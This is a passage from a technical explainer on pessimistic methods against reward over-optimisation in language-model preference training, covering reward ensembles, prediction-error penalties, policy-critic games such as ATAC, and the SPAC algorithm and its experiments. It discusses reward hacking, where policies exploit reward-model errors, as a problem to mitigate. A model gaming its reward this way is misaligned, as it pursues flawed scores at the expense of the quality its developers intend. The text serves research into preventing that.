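An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The members should agree where the labels determine the reward and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. A pessimistic score is the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose five members score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another −1.0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The second response has the higher average (1.2 against 1.0), but using the lowest score ranks the first higher.

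Researchers tried this on language models in 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued for it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues wrote in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If every member has learned to give longer answers higher scores, they will all score a rambling answer too high, and their agreement will make the estimate look safe. Suppose the shared error is +2 and each member also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of five scores is still about 1.4 too high on average. Shared errors are likely because the members are usually trained on the same labels and share an architecture and pre-trained network.

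The four-response problem is an extreme case. With linear rewards, the data-fit loss has a single minimum within the bounds, so every member ends up with the same weights whatever its starting point. They all give response 1 its inflated reward of 1.5, so the spread is zero. The confidence set catches this error because it also includes functions that fit slightly worse, and correcting the first feature's weight raises the total loss by only about 1.1, regardless of n. Training each member on a random resample of the data would also help, since about 37% of resamples would leave out the unlucky comparison.

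### Penalising prediction error

A more recent method needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, where N is now the number of candidate responses. The method is called caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since these are likely to be new. Caution penalises responses that the network predicts badly, because they too are likely to be new.

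The method freezes the reward model and takes the activations of one of its hidden layers as a target, T(x, y). A smaller network, P(x, y), learns to predict these activations on ordinary responses from the language model, which takes prompts but no preference labels. The score of a new response is

r̂(x, y) − k · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The prediction error should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. Calculating it takes about as much compute as scoring the response with the reward model.

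Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used problems with checkable answers, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

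| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from over-optimisation. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy drops 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with N.

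The last row shows selection by the penalty alone, which ignores the reward and picks the most typical response. It did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the two harder sets. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding atypical responses, whatever their estimated reward. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the answer ignored the required format.

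Accuracy depended heavily on what the predictor had to match. When the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own activations, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Full-sized predictors had about half the prediction error of small ones but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to detect.

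Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they describe as somewhat strong. Outside that setting, the penalised score is not guaranteed to be a true lower bound. Prediction error can reveal a mistake that a whole ensemble would share if the response is unusual. But it measures how familiar a response is, and a familiar response can still have a badly estimated reward. For example, a predictor trained on the compared responses in the four-response problem would give response 1 almost no penalty.

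## How does pessimism become a game between a policy and a critic?

Pointwise pessimism lowers the reward of every response, including responses that the policy never writes. This is more than necessary, because the proof that single-policy coverage is enough uses only a lower bound on each policy's expected reward.

The difference can be large. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses, and each estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting two standard errors from every response's estimated reward lowers the policy's estimated reward by 2. But the errors partly cancel in the average, so its standard error is only 0.1. Subtracting two standard errors from the average lowers the policy's estimated reward by only 0.2. Correlated errors cancel less, so the difference is smaller.

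*On-average pessimism* bounds only this average. FREEHAND already uses it, although Ji and colleagues group FREEHAND with the pointwise methods. A critic searches for one bad but plausible reward function at a time, which avoids computing FREEHAND's confidence set.

### The origin in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. The data there record states, actions, rewards and next states rather than preference labels. A value function predicts the total future reward of taking an action and then following a given policy. The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. A function that clearly violates this equation on the data cannot be the true value function.

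Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the Bellman equation much as FREEHAND later used preference labels. For each policy, they keep every value function that nearly satisfies the equation on the data and take the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. They then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For linear value functions with d features and a small number of actions, their bound guarantees the same accuracy with about 1/d as much data as the best earlier pointwise method.

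Searching through all policies this way is intractable, so Xie and colleagues also give a second algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which replaces the hard limit on the Bellman error with a penalty. In each round, a critic minimises the current policy's starting value plus λ times the Bellman error, and the policy then shifts towards the actions to which the critic assigns the highest values. PSPI has a weaker guarantee. In general, its error bound shrinks as n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much. They ran no experiments.

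### Adversarially Trained Actor Critic

A year later, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced ATAC in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its critic lowers the estimated difference between the policy's value and the value of the policy that collected the data, an approach called *relative pessimism*. PSPI's critic instead lowers the estimate of the policy's own value, which they call *absolute pessimism*.

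ATAC also treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy leads, and the critic follows with its own best reply.

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots. They compared it with five earlier methods and with a neural-network version of PSPI, an algorithm that had not been tested before. The table gives four of the final policy's results, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

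| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | ATAC | PSPI version | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 112.2 |
| halfcheetah-random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |

ATAC matched or beat the earlier methods on most datasets. It did badly on halfcheetah-random, where the researchers say their fixed learning rate was unsuitable. On the datasets built from human demonstrations, such as pen-human, no method matched the data-collecting policy. The researchers suspect that no policy in ATAC's policy class could reproduce the human demonstrator, which would violate an assumption of their theory.

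Relative pessimism also made the choice of the weight λ (which Cheng and colleagues call β) less critical. On one dataset, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for values from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. The pattern was weaker across the benchmark. Over all values of λ, random seeds and checkpoints, the median ATAC policy beat the data-collecting policy on 11 of the 16 datasets that did not involve human demonstrations. For the scores in the table, the researchers picked the best λ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a developer with only fixed data can't do.

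### The game for preference data

Ji and colleagues adapt this game to language models. There is no next state and no Bellman equation, so the critic has to explain the preference labels instead. As before, L(f) is the data-fit loss of a reward function f, and A(π, f) is the policy's advantage over the reference policy under f. The two players solve different problems:

policy (leads): maximise over π: A(π, f_π)

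critic (follows): f_π minimises over f: A(π, f) + λ · L(f).

To estimate A, one samples a response from the policy and another from the reference policy for each prompt, scores both with f, and averages the differences. The data-fit weight λ determines how much the critic's fit may worsen to achieve a lower score. The critic ignores the labels when λ = 0 and, when λ is very large, keeps to the best-fitting rewards wherever the labels determine them.

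### A worked example

This example uses the same three responses, a, b and c, with new data. Many raters have compared a with b, and 75% of them prefer a. Nobody has compared c with anything. The reference policy produces a and b half the time each and never produces c.

Suppose first that the policy writes a with probability p and b otherwise. Let g = f(a) − f(b) be the critic's gap between the two rewards. The policy's advantage is then (p − 0.5) · g, and the data-fit loss is

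L = −0.75 · log σ(g) − 0.25 · log σ(−g).

The slope of this loss in g is σ(g) − 0.75. At the critic's best reply, the slope of its whole objective is zero, so (p − 0.5) + λ(σ(g) − 0.75) = 0. Rearranged, this gives

σ(g) = 0.75 − (p − 0.5)/λ.

If the policy copies the reference policy (p = 0.5), the critic can't improve its objective by distorting the reward gap, so it matches the raters' 75%. As the policy's probability of writing a rises above 0.5, the critic lowers a's reward relative to b's. With λ = 5 and p = 1, for example, the critic puts the chance that a beats b at only 65%, a gap of 0.62 instead of 1.10.

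The policy commits first, so its best choice allows for this reply. Writing a more often increases the factor (p − 0.5) but shrinks the gap that multiplies it. The best compromise depends on λ:

| λ | Probability of a | Critic's gap | Advantage under the critic | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
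| 5 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Very large | 100% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When λ is below about 4.1, the policy writes a with probability 0.5 + 0.122λ, and above that it always writes a. As λ goes to 0, the policy imitates the reference policy, because every other policy would look worse than it under some reward function. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe imitation learning as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning.

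In this example a small λ only does harm, because the raters' 75% is reliable and a is truly better than b. Pessimism helps because of c. No label limits c's reward, so the critic can set it as low as the bounds allow without fitting the labels any worse. Suppose rewards lie between −2 and 2 and λ is 5. If the policy moves 1% of its probability from a to c, the critic places c four points below a, and the policy's score falls from 0.31 to 0.27. The critic penalizes such a move at every λ, and would do so even if c were the best response.

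If the reference policy wrote c 10% of the time, the critic could also penalise a policy that wrote c less often than that, as FREEHAND's worst case did earlier.

### What absolute pessimism would do

The same example shows the use of subtracting the reference policy's score. Suppose the critic minimised E_π[f] + λ · L(f) instead. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so the critic would first lower everything until b reached the bottom of the allowed range. The remaining gap would satisfy

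σ(g) = 0.75 − p/λ,

as long as this gives a positive gap. The critic now lowers the gap for all the probability that the policy puts on a, when before it did so only for the part above one half. At λ = 1, the policy's best choice is to write a only 12% of the time and b the other 88%. Its true reward is then 0.42 lower than the reference policy's, even though three-quarters of raters prefer a.

In this example absolute pessimism beats the reference policy only when λ is above about 4.1, whereas relative pessimism never falls below it.

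### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the critic had to commit first, again with λ = 1. The policy would always write a if the critic's gap were positive and b if it were negative, and the critic's best choice would be a gap of zero. Every mixture of a and b, including always writing b, would then be an equally good reply, so the critic's choice doesn't determine which policy to use.

Cheng and colleagues make a similar criticism of conservative Q-learning, an earlier pessimistic method that derives its policy from the critic. They show that if such a critic ignores the rewards in the data, it can assign every action the same value, which leaves the policy arbitrary. Under the same conditions, ATAC's policy, which moves first, does no worse than the policy that collected the data.

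The game also differs from a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The critic minimises A + λL, but the policy maximises only A. In the zero-sum version, the policy would maximise A + λL and so be rewarded for making the critic fit poorly. At λ = 1, this reward raises the policy's probability of writing *a* from 62% to 75%, where the critic's gap is zero.

This distinction affects how to train the policy. An ordinary gradient step treats the critic as fixed, so it increases the probability of a whenever the gap is positive. At λ = 1 and p = 0.7, the gap is 0.20, so the step would increase that probability. But the critic would then shrink the gap. When this change is included, the slope of the policy's objective is −0.61, so the leader should lower the probability of a.

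Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, apply this correction to offline reinforcement learning. The policy, as leader, follows the total derivative, which adds the effect of the critic's changing response to the ordinary gradient. They prove that their method converges to a local solution of the Stackelberg game and report that it matches or outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Each step is more complicated because the correction depends on the curvature of the critic's objective.

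### Why the policy cannot fall far below the reference

In the example, the policy was no worse than the reference policy at any λ. A short proof shows that this holds in general, apart from a small error due to finite data. The proof assumes that the critic's class contains the true reward r*, that the policy's class contains the reference policy, and that both players find their best moves.

First, as with FREEHAND, the leader could have chosen the reference policy, which scores 0 under every critic. So if f̂ is the critic's reply to the chosen policy π̂, then

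A(π̂, f̂) ≥ 0.

Second, the critic could have answered with the true reward. Since it preferred f̂,

A(π̂, f̂) + λ · L(f̂) ≤ A(π̂, r*) + λ · L(r*).

Combining the two inequalities gives

A(π̂, r*) ≥ −λ · [L(r*) − L(f̂)].

The left-hand side is the policy's true advantage over the reference policy. With unlimited data, no reward function fits the labels better than the true one, so the bracket cannot be positive. The policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy for any λ. Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ATAC.

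With finite data, some other reward function may fit the labels slightly better than r* by chance. Ji and colleagues use a standard bound: if the class contains N reward functions, the bracket is at most log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million functions, 33,000 comparisons and δ = 5%, the policy can fall below the reference policy by at most about 0.0005λ, which is 0.0025 at λ = 5 but 0.5 at λ = 1,000. A language model can express far more than a million reward functions, so these figures only illustrate how the bound behaves. Estimating A from a limited sample of responses adds a further error that shrinks as 1/√n.

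The proof assumes neither coverage nor an accurate critic, so even a critic that ignores the labels leaves the policy no worse than the reference policy. It does assume that the policy class contains the reference policy. That assumption may have failed for ATAC on human demonstrations, but it holds when a language model starts training as the reference policy. If other models wrote the responses that represent the reference policy in A, the guarantee compares the policy with those models instead, and the trained model may be unable to match them.

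### Solving the game by repeated play

The proof assumes that the leader can search all policies and anticipate the critic's reply to each. In practice, the players take turns. If the policy switches completely to whichever response the latest critic scores highest, the process may never settle. At λ = 1, for example, the critic's reply to the reference policy has a gap of 1.10, so the policy switches to always writing a. The critic's next reply has a gap of −1.10, so the policy switches to always writing b. The critic then raises a's reward as far as the bounds allow, and the policy switches back to a.

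Smaller steps avoid this cycle. Ji and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues before them, use exponential weights. In round t, the critic finds its best reply f_t to the current policy π_t, and the policy then changes to

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(f_t(x, y)/η).

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger η gives smaller steps. In the example with η = 10, the first round raises the probability of a from 50% to 52.7%, and later rounds keep raising it until the critic's gap reaches zero.

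This is a *no-regret* method. Regret is the extra score that one fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of critics. A method has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, even when each critic is chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. With rewards between −R and R, Ji and colleagues bound the average regret against a policy π° after T rounds by

2R²/η + η · KL(π° ‖ π₁)/T,

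where π₁ is the starting policy. The best choice of η makes this 2R · √(2 · KL(π° ‖ π₁)/T). In the example, the KL divergence from the starting policy to always writing a is 0.69. If R is 1, the bound is 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.024 after 10,000.

The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. The algorithm therefore returns a mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random and uses it for the whole response. The comparison with any good policy π° has three parts:

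A(π°, r*) − A(π_t, r*) ≤ [A(π°, r*) − A(π°, f_t)] + [A(π°, f_t) − A(π_t, f_t)] + λ · [L(r*) − L(f_t)].

The first bracket is how far the critic underestimates π°. It is small if the data cover π° and λ is large enough to make the critic fit the labels. The second bracket is the regret in that round, which becomes small on average. The last term is the same finite-data error as before, and it grows with λ. The learned policy can therefore compete with a good policy only if λ is neither too small nor too large.

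If π° is the reference policy, the first bracket is zero, because the reference policy has no advantage over itself under either reward. The mixture can then be worse than the reference policy by at most the average regret plus the finite-data error. So the safety property still holds without a leader that looks ahead.

Ji and colleagues present these updates as a way to solve the original game, but the updates don't always find its Stackelberg solution. In the example at λ = 1, they settle where the critic's gap is zero, which is the solution of the zero-sum version. There the policy writes a 75% of the time, compared with 62% at the Stackelberg solution. The difference helps in this case, because the policy's true advantage is 0.27 instead of 0.13. At λ = 5, the policy always writes a in both solutions.

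Neural networks only approximate these updates. ATAC replaces the critic's best reply with gradient steps 1,000 times larger than the policy's, which keeps the critic close to its best reply as the policy changes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policy optimiser has no formal no-regret guarantee for neural networks. They also kept single policies instead of the mixture, and performance depended on which checkpoint they kept. On the hopper-medium dataset, the best checkpoint scored 102.8 and the final one 85.6.

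For a language model, even one exact exponential-weights step is infeasible to compute, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum like DPO's Z(x). Ji and colleagues remove this sum with the same algebra that DPO uses.

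## How does Self-Play with Adversarial Critic train a language model?

Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC) is an algorithm for playing the game between policy and critic with a language model. Xiang Ji, Sanjeev Kulkarni, Mengdi Wang and Tengyang Xie published it in June 2024. Like DPO, SPAC derives the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so one network serves as both policy and critic.

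### From a critic to a single loss

Ji and colleagues begin with a theoretical version, which is the repeated play described in the previous section. Each of its T rounds has two steps, and the result is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds:

1. Find the reward function f_t that minimises the critic's objective, A(π_t, f) + λ · L(f).
2. Reweight the policy: π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(f_t(x, y)/η) / Z_t(x).

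This version requires the sum Z_t(x), which nobody can compute, and keeps a reward model in memory alongside the policy. Training two models at different speeds can also be unstable.

The way out is to solve step 2 for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO:

f_t(x, y) = η · log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) + η · log Z_t(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. The critic's objective contains rewards only as differences between two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels everywhere. What remains is the score

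s(x, y) = η · log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)),

and choosing a reward function becomes the same thing as choosing the next policy. Step 1 turns into

minimise over π: (1/n) Σⱼ [s(xⱼ, yⱼ) − s(xⱼ, yⱼ′)] − (λ/n) Σᵢ log σ(s(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − s(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

Here yⱼ is a new response generated by π_t for prompt xⱼ, and yⱼ′ is a response that represents the reference policy. Ji and colleagues allow yⱼ′ to be either the preferred or the rejected response from the data, and in their experiment they average the scores of the two. The second sum is the DPO loss, with π_t in place of the reference policy. The policy that minimises the whole expression is π_{t+1}, so step 2 needs no separate computation.

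The loss designed to lower the policy's score also produces the next policy, because the critic's score s is the change in a response's log-probability from one round to the next, multiplied by η. Giving a response a lower score therefore means giving it a lower probability in the next round.

### What an update does to each response

As written, this loss often has no minimum. Suppose the policy writes a response that appears in no comparison. Training can then reduce the first sum without limit by pushing that response's probability towards zero, and no value of λ prevents this. The theory rules it out by assuming bounded rewards. In the experiment, Ji and colleagues instead replace the first sum with

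−(1/n) Σⱼ log σ(mⱼ), where mⱼ = ½ s(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) + ½ s(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻) − s(xⱼ, yⱼ).

This looks like the DPO loss for an invented comparison in which the two responses from the data, averaged together, always beat the policy's own response.

The table gives the push on each response's log-probability at the start of a round, in units of η, assuming λ = 1. SPIN, covered in the next subsection, here uses the preferred responses as its examples of good answers.

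| Method | Policy's own response | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| SPIN | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| SPAC | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

SPAC pushes the probability of the preferred response up more than DPO does, and pushes that of the rejected response down less. Later in a round, it can push the rejected response's probability up too, for example if the preferred response scores more than 1.10 above the rejected one while the policy's own response still has a score equal to their average. The actual changes in probability also depend on the network's shared parameters.

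In Liu and colleagues' example with responses a, b and c, nothing in DPO's loss held down the probability of c. SPAC fixes this by pushing down the policy's own responses. If the policy generates c, then c will be among its samples in the next round, and the loss will lower c's probability.

However, the policy generates its samples at the start of each round, so the loss doesn't penalise drift towards new responses until the next round, and nothing corrects drift in the final round.

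### DPO and SPIN as limits

When λ is very large, only the labels matter, and a single round from the reference policy is DPO. When λ is 0, the labels have no effect, and the remaining term is *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced five months before SPAC.

SPIN needs prompts with good answers, but it doesn't need preference labels. In each round, the latest model writes its own answers to the prompts, then trains on pairs that treat the data's answer as preferred and its own as rejected. Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game much like SPAC's, with a critic that separates the data's answers from the model's. They put the score difference inside a log-sigmoid because a linear loss would drive the scores of the model's own answers to minus infinity.

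They prove that the process can come to rest only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the data's. The quality of the data is therefore a ceiling, as they acknowledge. In SPAC's notation, with p_data for the distribution of the data's answers, an exact round of SPIN gives

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · (p_data(y | x) / π_t(y | x))^(1/η).

With η = 1, one round of exact minimization makes the model match the data. Smaller values overshoot. Suppose the data contain two answers equally often and the model gives the first one 60%. At η = 0.1, the value in Ji and colleagues' experiment, an exact round would lower that to about 2.5%, and the next would raise it to nearly 100%. The formula implies that exact rounds converge only if η is above 0.5. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, which limits the overshoot.

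Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on the same data. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. From the second round on, the model beat a version of itself trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The answers that SPIN treated as good came from OpenAI models, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger system.

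In later experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's average score fell after iteration 2. They attribute this to SPIN's loss. When the model's answer is identical to the one in the data, the difference between their scores is zero whatever the parameters, so the loss is constant and provides no gradient. Their alternative trains the model to classify each answer separately as real or self-generated. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) also aims to make SPIN more stable.

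In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause, which is that SPIN places no bound on its implied rewards. In their runs, SPIN's gradients shrank from about 10⁴ to about 10⁻⁴, while a version with bounded targets kept them between about 10 and 100. The experiments covered three models with five random seeds each. After three rounds on Qwen3-4B, the bounded version averaged 66.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for SPIN and 64.9 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

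SPAC is less prone to the first problem, because the preference labels still give training a direction when the model's answers match the data's. The second problem applies to SPAC too, because its scores have the same form and are unbounded.

### The theorem

Ji and colleagues' guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The n comparisons are independent, and the reference policy wrote both responses in each.
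- The class of reward functions has N members, all with rewards between −R and R, and contains the true reward r*.
- The data cover the best policy π*. Their coefficient C is finite, where C² is the largest possible ratio between a reward function's mean squared error on π* and its mean squared error on the data. Both errors concern reward gaps between two responses.

If λ and η have the right size, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mixture's loss compared with π* is at most a constant times

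C · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n) + R · √(log(N/δ)/n) + R · √(KL(π* ‖ π₁)/T).

The first term is the error from learning rewards with a limited number of labels. As in FREEHAND's bound, κ is large when rewards can differ so much that the labels are nearly certain. The second term is the error from estimating the policy's advantage with a finite sample of responses. The last is the error from stopping after T policies, and it is larger if the best policy is far from the starting one. The preference data has to cover only π*.

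The proof starts from the previous section's comparison with a good policy, here π*. It splits the last part of that comparison into the critic's estimate of the current policy's advantage and the true advantage, which makes four parts in all. Averaging the regret over the rounds gives the last term of the bound.

What remains to bound is how far the critic underrates π*. A critic that fits the labels well must be close to r* on the data, and coverage extends this to π*. Leaving out constants, the underestimate is at most

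C²κ²/λ + λ · [L(f_t) − L(r*)] + λ · log(N/δ)/n.

The middle term cancels the finite-data error λ · [L(r*) − L(f_t)] from the earlier comparison, which leaves C²κ²/λ + λ · log(N/δ)/n. A small λ makes the first of these terms large because the critic can distort the labels too freely. A large λ makes the second large because the critic follows chance patterns in the labels. The best compromise is

λ ∝ C · κ · √(n / log(N/δ)),

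so four times as many comparisons call for twice the λ. (The published theorem divides by κ here because one step of its proof omits a factor of κ². Restoring the factor changes λ but leaves the final bound as stated.)

The theorem shows how the loss scales, but it gives no useful guarantee for a model of realistic size. If every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, log N is about 78 billion. With 60,000 comparisons, the second term alone is then over 1,000R, but no policy can lose more than 2R.

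### The experiment

Ji and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They shuffled the comparisons and split them into three equal parts, one for each round. In each round, the current policy generated one response to each of 20,000 prompts, and the model then trained for two passes through that round's comparisons. They set λ to 1 and η to 0.1.

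For comparison, they trained the same starting model with DPO for two passes through all the data, and with SPIN for three rounds, using the preferred responses as good answers. They also evaluated Zephyr-7B-β, an existing model trained with DPO from the same starting point on the same dataset. The table shows scores on three of the six benchmarks and the average across all six.

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
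|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.11 | 43.03 | 39.65 | 60.10 |
| DPO | 62.20 | 49.52 | 36.01 | 61.95 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 63.40 | 55.14 | 33.51 | 62.29 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 59.98 | 57.66 | 38.97 | 62.68 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 58.87 | 54.49 | 41.24 | 62.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 57.59 | 53.97 | 34.87 | 60.57 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 62.20 | 54.43 | 38.67 | 63.05 |
| SPAC, round 2 | 64.33 | 55.54 | 41.55 | 64.35 |
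| SPAC, round 3 | 65.10 | 55.78 | 40.86 | 64.47 |

SPAC has the highest average, and it overtook DPO after training on a third of the comparisons. It also kept improving while SPIN declined. These results fit the theoretical claim that λ should be neither too small nor too large, since SPIN corresponds to λ = 0 and DPO to a very large λ. But the methods differ in other ways too. DPO used no new responses or repeated rounds, and SPIN never used the rejected responses. Running SPAC with several values of λ would have tested the claim more directly.

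About half of SPAC's gain over the starting model comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The two DPO models differ by 5.6 points on this benchmark despite sharing a starting point and a dataset, so training details alone can change the score considerably. SPAC scores only 0.6 points higher than the better of the two. Ji and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the experiments were repeated.

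GSM8K scores fell for both DPO models but not for SPAC. Ji and colleagues suggest that models forget some mathematics because UltraFeedback contains no mathematical reasoning problems, and they conjecture that pessimism limits this forgetting. However, SPIN is more pessimistic than SPAC, and its score fell by nearly five points by its third round.

None of these benchmark results measure over-estimation. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers. Only GSM8K scores text the model writes. Showing that SPAC reduces over-optimisation would require tracking the true quality of the policy's responses as the policy moves away from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model.

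### How closely the experiment follows the theory

Huang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, include SPAC among the algorithms that are "not feasible to implement in a way that is faithful to theory". Tengyang Xie is an author of both their paper and the SPAC paper. The remark is brief, but comparing SPAC's theorem with its experiment supports it.

The most visible difference is the value of λ. The experiment used λ = 1, while √n is 141 for 20,000 comparisons. Ji and colleagues say that a very large λ makes optimisation numerically unstable, and that the log-sigmoid keeps the same balance without a large λ. This is partly right, because the log-sigmoid weakens the critic term as the margin m grows, which is equivalent to multiplying λ by 1 + e^m. The factor is 2 when the margin is zero and reaches 141 when the margin is about 4.9. At η = 0.1, a margin of 4.9 means that the log-probability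 of the policy's own response has fallen by 49 relative to the responses in the data. Over 300 tokens, that is a drop in relative probability of about 15% per token, which training could plausibly produce. But the factor differs between responses and changes during training, whereas the proof requires a single λ.

The log-sigmoid can also change which policy the method learns. In the earlier example, 75% of raters prefer a to b, and the reference policy writes each 50% of the time. At λ = 1 and η = 0.1, exact updates with the original loss make the policy alternate between writing a 50% of the time and nearly always, for an average of 75%. With the log-sigmoid, the policy writes a nearly always after the first round and stays there. This policy is better in this example, but it is also less pessimistic.

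The theory also assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, but Ji and colleagues note that the responses in UltraFeedback come from much stronger models than their own. The critic term therefore trains the policy to imitate those models, which could improve benchmark scores even if pessimism had no effect. If the reference policy had written the data, the critic term of the original loss would average zero in the first round, because the policy's samples and the data would come from the same distribution.

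The theorem also assumes one fixed class of reward functions that contains the true reward r*. But in SPAC, the class consists of all scores η · log(π/π_t) that the network can express, so it changes whenever π_t does. For the class to contain r* in every round, the network would always have to be able to represent π_t reweighted by exp(r*/η). Chen and colleagues note that the class in SPIN also depends on the current policy, and that a language model may be unable to represent the reweighted policy exactly.

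The theorem also covers a mixture of all the policies, while the table scores each round separately. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same mismatch in their analysis of self-play. A mixture of the starting model and SPAC's three trained policies would average about 63.0 on the benchmarks, above DPO but only slightly above SPIN's best round. With so few policies, the theory guarantees little about this mixture. Even with the best η, the regret bound from the previous section is below the maximum possible loss only if the best policy is within a KL divergence of 2 of the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling with n = 19 moves a policy about that far.

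Ji and colleagues report a loss close to zero in the third round, which suggests that the policy was still changing. They take it as a sign that SPAC had nearly converged, but if a round leaves the policy unchanged, every score s is zero and the two log-sigmoid terms add up to 2 · log 2, or 1.39. A loss near zero means that the policy had moved a long way from where the round began, even though the benchmark scores had levelled off.

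### Replications and related games

Independent tests of SPAC are hard to find. In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Ji and colleagues linked to no models or datasets, though a replication might not be listed there.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the Stackelberg idea to preferences in another way, by having both players write responses. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower sees that answer before writing its own. Because the follower reacts to the actual answer and not just to the leader's policy, the leader gains nothing by randomising. In SPAC's game, the critic responds to the whole distribution, so the best policy can be a mixture, such as writing response *a* 62% of the time.

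Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a game between a leader and a follower to find errors in preference models. The follower looks for comparisons on which an ensemble of models disagrees, and the leader tries to keep the disagreement low. People could then label the comparisons found this way, which SPAC's fixed dataset doesn't allow. Formenti et al. prove that the final policies converge when the set of responses is small enough to list, so their guarantee doesn't depend on averaging over the rounds.

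## Can the critic be folded into a single training loss?

In SPAC, the policy generates new responses in every round. Liu and colleagues remove both the rounds and the critic. Their method, *Regularized Preference Optimization* (RPO), trains the policy once on the fixed comparisons, using the DPO loss plus an imitation loss that raises the probability of good example responses. They derive this combined loss from a game against a critic, but the derivation works only if the class of reward functions meets a condition that neural networks generally don't.

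### One payoff for both players

In RPO's game, the policy maximises and the critic minimises the same quantity:

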